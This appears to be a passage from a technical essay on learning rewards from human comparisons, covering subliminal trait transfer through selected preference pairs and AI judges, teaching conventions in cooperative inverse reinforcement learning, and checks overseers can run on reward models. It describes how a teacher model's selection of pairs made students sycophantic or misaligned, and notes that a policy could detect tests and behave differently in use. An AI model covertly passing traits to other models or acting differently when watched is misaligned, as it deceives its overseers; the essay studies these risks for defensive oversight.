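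The teacher doesn't even need to write the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary set of comparisons and leave every label unchanged. They only choose which pairs to keep. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to a prompt x, y⁻ is the other answer, and s is an instruction describing the trait, they score each pair by

[log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)].

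The score measures how much the instruction strengthens a teacher model's preference for the answer that already has the better label. A student model then trains on only the highest-scoring pairs.

Each pair is only very weakly connected to the trait, but the connections add up. Suppose each pair pushes the student one unit in a random direction among 10,000 dimensions. A typical push moves it about 0.01 units towards or away from the trait. Over 25,000 pairs picked at random, these movements mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1.6 units, but if every pair pushes 0.01 units towards the trait, the total is 250 units.

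Aden-Ali and colleagues used this method to make students answer in Spanish, although the original data contained no Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used it to pick 25,000 pairs from 740,000, and students trained on those pairs became sycophantic or misaligned. In both cases the effect also appeared when the student and teacher were different models, so using unrelated models isn't a complete safeguard.

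A judge's labels can also pass a trait to the learner when the learner writes the outcomes itself. Magistrali and colleagues had a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt. A copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, labeled the best and worst sequences. Training on these labels raised the student's preference for that animal, and training on the reversed labels lowered it. Each comparison carried a single bit. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect, but the results varied between animals.

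Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in reinforcement learning, where the student sees only its own outputs and the judge's scores. They ran 48 versions of the experiment and established transfer in 17. The effects were small, often a change of a few per cent in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and in several of the 17 the student's sampled answers hardly changed. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourite animals. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

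Kim and Choi then used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these preferences did appear in the students' answers. This matters for data sets that language models help to label or check, such as the one used to train the Skywork reward models. But in all of these experiments a policy acquired the preference, and none tested whether a separate reward model fitted to the same labels would acquire it.

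In practice, this failure differs from the previous one in who chooses the examples. The hidden message would have no effect on a persistent learner that has received a full teaching set, whoever chose the rest of the data. If the learner isn't persistent, the overseer has reason to commit in advance to a rule for selecting comparisons, rather than leave the selection to a copy of the model she is training.

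### When coordination is wanted

A shared convention between teacher and learner can be useful as well as dangerous, because a learner that assumes a teacher chose its examples can infer more from each one.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is a separate goal.

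In one of their examples, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

| | Person makes two staples | Person makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the person's items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
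| What the robot then makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.9 | 50 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51 |

Making two staples is the best choice in isolation, but the robot concludes from it only that θ is below one half. It then acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes only staples. By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

The person should make one of each when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A robot that knows this can infer from "one of each" that θ lies in that range. A robot that took the choice literally would infer that θ is exactly one half.

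In simulations with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach also gave the robot a better estimate of the reward, and better behaviour, than demonstrations that were only optimal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger versions of the game. In its solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets the actions as teaching, and the person gets more value as a result.

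The best possible pair of strategies assumes the person and the robot coordinate perfectly before the person learns the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest such strategies could help train people to teach better.

### Mistaking a person for a teacher

A robot that expects teaching can make serious mistakes if the person is just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that watches someone walk to a goal. It already knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too.

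Suppose the person takes the pavement. Someone who isn't teaching would do this half the time if grass is allowed and every time if it isn't. A robot that starts with even odds and interprets her choice literally now puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. But if grass were allowed, someone who was teaching would have walked on it to show this. A robot that expects teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it is wrong if grass is allowed and the person wasn't teaching.

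The opposite mistake is less harmful. Milli and Dragan prove this for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Let U(person, robot) be that payoff, with each of them either literal or teaching, where a "teaching" robot is one that expects to be taught. Then

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching).

The first inequality holds because the teaching robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person. The second holds because a teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is literal.

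They also tested the two robots on demonstrations by 60 people, who moved through grids with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some participants were just trying to score points. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal robot inferred the reward more accurately in both groups, although its lead wasn't statistically significant among the people who were trying to teach.

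Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture of people, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That fall is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Using a model that predicted people's actions better didn't fix the problem, because better predictions of behaviour don't always lead to better inferences about the reward behind it.

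The experiment used demonstrations in small grids, so it doesn't measure the risk for comparisons. But the proof applies to any shared-payoff game that meets its assumptions, including one where the person gives corrections.

### Two corrections or every side

In the pool of ten comparisons with two free weights, an overseer needs two corrections if the learner uses the agreed order, which favours regions with the lowest corners. If the learner doesn't use that order, she has to label every side of her region.

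The convention halves the average number of labels. Without it, each region needs one label per side, and the 56 regions have 200 sides in total. With the agreed order, 45 regions have a lowest corner and need two labels each. The other 11 continue downwards forever. Ten of them need one label each, and the eleventh is the learner's first choice and needs none, so the total is 100.

If the learner doesn't use that order, the two labels can leave many regions open. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four wedges, so each wedge contains an average of 14 of the 56 regions. A learner that prefers high corners would usually settle on a different region from the one the overseer meant. The only mistake would be her belief about the learner's preferences, since all her labels would be true and the learner would be persistent.

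Human error makes the saving larger in absolute terms. The table uses the earlier voting formula, with independent errors on 25% of votes and 95% overall confidence.

| What the overseer labels | Corrections | Votes in total | Learner it works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines at the lowest corner | 2 | 60 | One that uses the agreed order |
| Every side of a four-sided region | 4 | 144 | Any that fits every label |
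| Every side of a ten-sided region | 10 | 430 | Any that fits every label |

For a four-sided region, the overseer needs 84 extra votes to avoid depending on the learner's preferences. This seems worthwhile unless she has strong evidence of what those preferences are. Labelling every side also does no harm if the learner uses the agreed order, since the extra labels are true and the learner is persistent.

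When the policy produces the comparisons, the larger set has one disadvantage: the policy has to produce more of them. If it never produces the comparison for one side of a ten-sided region, the overseer has to notice the gap and write that comparison herself.

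## Checking that the reward is fixed and the condition holds

After giving her corrections, the overseer needs to check whether they worked. She can search for another reward that fits the same labels, add more true corrections to see if anything changes, retrain the model from scratch, and test it on comparisons that the learner had no part in producing. The search comes first because it takes the least work, requiring no new labels or training when the reward is linear.

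### Searching for a second reward

The search starts from a reward that fits every correction. If no reward fits them all, some labels contradict each other or the reward class is too narrow, and the overseer has to fix the problem before searching.

For each unlabelled comparison in the pool, let z′ be the features of the answer that the current reward ranks higher, minus those of the other answer. Let zᵢ be the same difference for correction i. A computer then solves one linear programme:

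minimise w · z′, subject to w · zᵢ ≥ 0 for every correction i,

with the weight on one feature fixed to set the scale. If the minimum is negative, a second reward fits all the corrections but reverses this ranking. (The solution may turn some corrections into exact ties, but moving the weights slightly towards the current reward breaks them.)

Take the earlier pool of five comparisons and the overseer who weights accuracy, brevity and warmth at 1, 1 and 2. Suppose she labelled four of them but left out the revised answer that gains three points of accuracy and loses one point of warmth. If x is the weight on brevity and y the weight on warmth, the programme is

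minimise 3 − y, subject to ½ ≤ x ≤ 2, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 6.

The minimum is −2.5, at x = ½ and y = 5.5. The less extreme weights x = 1 and y = 4 also give a reward that fits all four labels but ranks the revised answer below the original, so the overseer has to label this comparison too.

If she had instead left out the last comparison in that pool, whose label follows from the other four, the minimum would be 1, so no reward in the class could reverse that label.

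The corrections pass if no minimum is negative. The overseer doesn't need to know her own weights to run this search, and each failure gives her a comparison to label next. But the search can't detect a false label, so it would confirm the wrong threshold in the earlier case where a persuasive description misled the shopping assistant's owner. It also doesn't cover comparisons outside the pool or rewards that aren't weighted sums of the chosen features.

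There is no such programme for a neural network. The overseer could add a reversed label to the data, retrain, and see whether the network still fits all the other labels. A large network can often fit almost any labels, so she should expect to find a rival reward this way for most comparisons. It is more useful to train several models and look at where they disagree, because this shows which rewards training produces.

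*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes an efficient way to find such disagreements. For each pair of reward models, the method selects the comparisons on which the two differ most. With ten models and ten comparisons per pair, this required 450 labels instead of 10,000. The method was designed to rank reward models, and its rankings were much more stable across repeated runs than those from randomly selected comparisons. An overseer can use the same selection to look for rivals, although failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

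### Adding corrections that the reward already satisfies

To test persistence, the overseer adds true corrections that are already consistent with the current reward, refits the model, and counts how many rankings in the pool change, which would be zero for a persistent learner.

An ordinary penalised Bradley-Terry model can fail this test without any hidden code. Suppose the pool contains the four trades from earlier, in which an answer gains one point of accuracy and loses one, three, five or seven points of brevity. The overseer accepts the trade that loses one point and refuses the trade that loses three. The fitted weights with a penalty of λ = 0.3 are about 0.81 on accuracy and 0.68 on brevity, which rank all four trades correctly.

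She adds five more comparisons in which she refuses a five-point loss. The model already gave each of these labels a probability of about 93%. After refitting, the weights are about 0.985 on accuracy and 0.998 on brevity, so the model now predicts that she would refuse the one-point loss that she had explicitly accepted.

The reason is the optimality condition Liu and Zhu use, in which every comparison pushes on the weights, even if the model already gets it right. Each added comparison initially pushes the accuracy weight down by 0.07 and the brevity weight up by 0.34, before the penalty and the other labels offset some of this. A larger lead makes the push smaller but never zero.

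Four added comparisons would not have changed any ranking, so testing them one at a time would have missed the problem. The strength of the penalty matters even more. With λ = 0.1, reversing the accepted trade would take about 100,000 of these comparisons. A support vector machine behaves differently because its loss is zero once the better answer leads by a point. Adding comparisons that already have this lead does not change its weights.

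A linear model passes if no ranking in the pool changes, even when the overseer adds large batches of the same kind of comparison. If it fails, she can weaken the penalty and repeat the test. A neural network needs a more lenient rule, because retraining it on the same data can also change rankings. The overseer should retrain it several times without the extra corrections and check that adding them changes no more rankings than retraining alone does.

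A learner could pass this check and still change its reward after a batch the tester didn't try. With only 20 unlabelled comparisons, there are more than a million possible batches to add, even without repeats.

### Evidence that more data can hurt

A correctly working learner can get worse with more data. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) showed that for some learners that minimise their training loss, expected performance can fall at any sample size. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) found that error peaks when a model can only just fit its training set.

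*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the performance of many standard classifiers changed with the size of the training set, using 265 tabular data sets. About 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, meaning that error rose at some point or, in some cases, only that the gains from extra data did not shrink steadily. The figure was 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network.

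More training examples can also make language models worse. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that performance on knowledge tests peaked after fine-tuning on 240 examples, and that further examples often reduced it significantly. With 1,920 examples, the result depended strongly on how well the model already knew the material.

For reward models, the evidence is harder to interpret because the extra labels may be wrong. Liu and colleagues got no improvement from adding 12 million unselected pairs. However, adding pairs that their checks had rejected, with the labels reversed, improved the reward model at every stage. In the final version, this raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Wrong labels therefore seem to explain at least part of why the unselected pairs didn't help.

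No published experiment appears to add only true, already satisfied corrections to a neural reward model and count how many rankings change. Average accuracy can't replace that count, because a model can improve overall while reversing a ranking that the overseer cares about.

### Refitting from a fresh start

If the corrections determine the reward, a model retrained from different starting weights should give the same rankings, and so should a model from another family. Changing the starting weights is a useful check for neural networks, but it adds nothing for a linear model with a penalty on every weight, because that model's loss has only one minimum and every starting point leads to it.

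The clearest early evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?*, which trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five random seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) and five fine-tuning seeds for each pretrained model. Accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time in both tasks trained on human preferences. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often.

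Reward models trained under the same conditions can still differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compared ten such models, with scores from 1 to 20. They measured how much the gap between the better answer's score and the other answer's score varied across models. Using the gap removes any constant shift in the scores.

| Type of comparison | Average variance of the lead | Median variance |
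|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A variance of 2.37 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1.5-point lead over another answer raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to 82%. The variances don't measure how often two models ranked a pair in opposite orders, since a lead can vary widely and still remain positive.

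These figures may also understate the effect of retraining, because the ten models shared one network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained that network with a single output layer, added nine more, froze the rest of the network, and trained only the output layers. An overseer running this check should retrain the whole network from the start. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives another reason to do so. Small changes made earlier in fine-tuning left larger barriers between the resulting language models, meaning that the loss rose more between one model's weights and the other's.

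Reward models trained on the same preference data can still differ if they are built on different model families. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom".

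Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Reducing this difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The same number did not eliminate the differences between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and either of the other two groups. One-word answers to broad questions may be far from anything in the preference data, in which case their scores would depend on the original language model.

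A model from an unrelated family is unlikely to pick up a hidden code that works only because the labeller and the learner share a network. Agreement between families is therefore evidence that the rankings come from the labels themselves. It isn't conclusive, because some of the subliminal effects described earlier also passed between different models. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right. In *Helping or Herding?*, every model in one group gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

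The reward model passes if every refit, in at least two families, ranks the pool the same way. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of refits. If a fresh refit has a chance p of disagreeing, the chance that n independent refits all agree is (1 − p)^n. If ten refits agree, p could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that p is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 agreeing refits, which is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. Any disagreement gives the overseer another comparison to label.

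### Testing on data the learner cannot affect

All the checks so far could pass even if the policy had kept a type of answer out of the pool or misled everyone who labelled it. The overseer therefore needs comparisons from a process the learner can't influence. She can set the rule for choosing the comparisons before training begins, take the prompts from an outside source, and keep the results out of the training data. People should label the answers without seeing the learner's explanations, and no copy of the learner should filter the pairs.

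The test pairs also have to be hard enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, preference data may teach a model about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness. Such pairs would also make a poor test. Liu and colleagues report results on a benchmark that varies the style of the two answers. An average over all the conditions would have hidden the drop in accuracy of one earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters, which picked the better answer 92.1% of the time in the easiest condition but only 54.0% of the time, close to guessing, in the hardest.

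*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration and the trained system's behaviour as well as accuracy. If a reward model is well calibrated, people agree with about 80% of the preferences to which it gives an 80% probability. The trained system's behaviour needs checking because training moves the policy towards answers that were rare in the original data. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models disagreed more about a policy's answers after the policy had been trained on one of those reward models. The overseer should therefore include in the check some answers from the trained policy, picked by the fixed rule and labelled by people who can verify them independently.

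The overseer should also test the reward in environments not used in training, since a single environment can leave some weights undetermined however much feedback it provides. By the same calculation as for refits, passing in ten randomly drawn environments, the number Larian and colleagues held out, still allows a failure rate of up to 26%. To show that the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, she needs 299 passes without a failure.

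A suitable pass rule sets the acceptable failure rate in advance and requires enough cases to show that the reward model meets it. The result applies only to environments like those the cases were drawn from, and it depends on the labellers. If they all favour longer answers, a reward model with the same bias will pass.

### Value alignment verification

Random testing takes so many cases because it assumes nothing about the reward. An overseer who knows her own reward and can assume that the system's reward is linear needs far fewer cases. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) describe such a procedure as a "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot.

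A robot passes if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the human's. The tester checks this by reusing the inequalities behind the behavioural equivalence class, which hold when switching from a best action to an inferior one for a single step never increases the expected return. The robot's weights must satisfy them strictly, which rules out ties and the reward that is zero everywhere. Linear programming removes the redundant inequalities, as it did for corrections.

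The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the robot reveals | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | At most k |
| The long-term value it gives to states and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two paths it prefers | A number that grows logarithmically, for random paths |
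| Only the action it takes | No number gives proof |

With ten features and actions that can each lead to three states, this means at most ten questions about rewards or 40 about values. Both methods solve equations for the robot's weights and then check the inequalities.

Choosing the paths deliberately can reduce the number of preference questions needed. In one small grid, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a green square and loses 1 point on each white square and 50 on each water square. Two questions are enough here, one to check that the robot prefers reaching the green square to visiting more white squares, and one to check that it prefers white squares to water.

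A teaching set can serve as a test in the same way, since the target is the only reward in the class that agrees with all of its labels. But if a model was trained on those labels, agreeing with them is weak evidence that its reward is in the class, because a model outside the class could also have fitted them.

Questions about a robot's actions can't give proof because the robot may choose its actions randomly. If it takes a bad action 1% of the time in some state, it has a 37% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore offer only heuristic tests for this case, such as asking what the robot would do in states where its choice reveals most about its reward.

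The proofs assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the human, and that its answers reflect that reward. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network could supply the features, and that the test may still be useful if the features match only approximately, though it would then be approximate and lose its guarantee.

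They also tried the method on simulated driving when the tester could express her values only through preferences. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified rewards with 100% accuracy, and one of them used six questions selected from 100 preferences. A small pilot with real human labels reached 72% accuracy.

Their most general result covers infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward but differ in their actions and dynamics. A tester can verify approximate alignment across all of them with two specially constructed environments, but she must be able to build any environment she likes and see the robot's entire optimal policy in both.

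### What finite tests cannot exclude

If the reward class is unrestricted, two rewards can agree on any finite set of tested comparisons and still disagree on any given untested one. The short tests in *Value Alignment Verification* avoid this only by assuming that the reward is linear. A finite number of answers can contradict that assumption but can't prove it, because a non-linear reward could give the same answers and differ elsewhere.

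Random tests can put an upper bound on how often failures occur, but not on how serious they are. If a reward model gives a dangerously high score to one answer in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding such an answer. The bound also holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. A policy that can detect when it is being tested could pass any number of tests and still behave differently in use.

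The overseer can test a reward model exhaustively only when the pool is finite and the model is fixed and always gives the same score to the same answer. The overseer can then check how the model ranks every pair, and the results hold for that pool until someone retrains the model.
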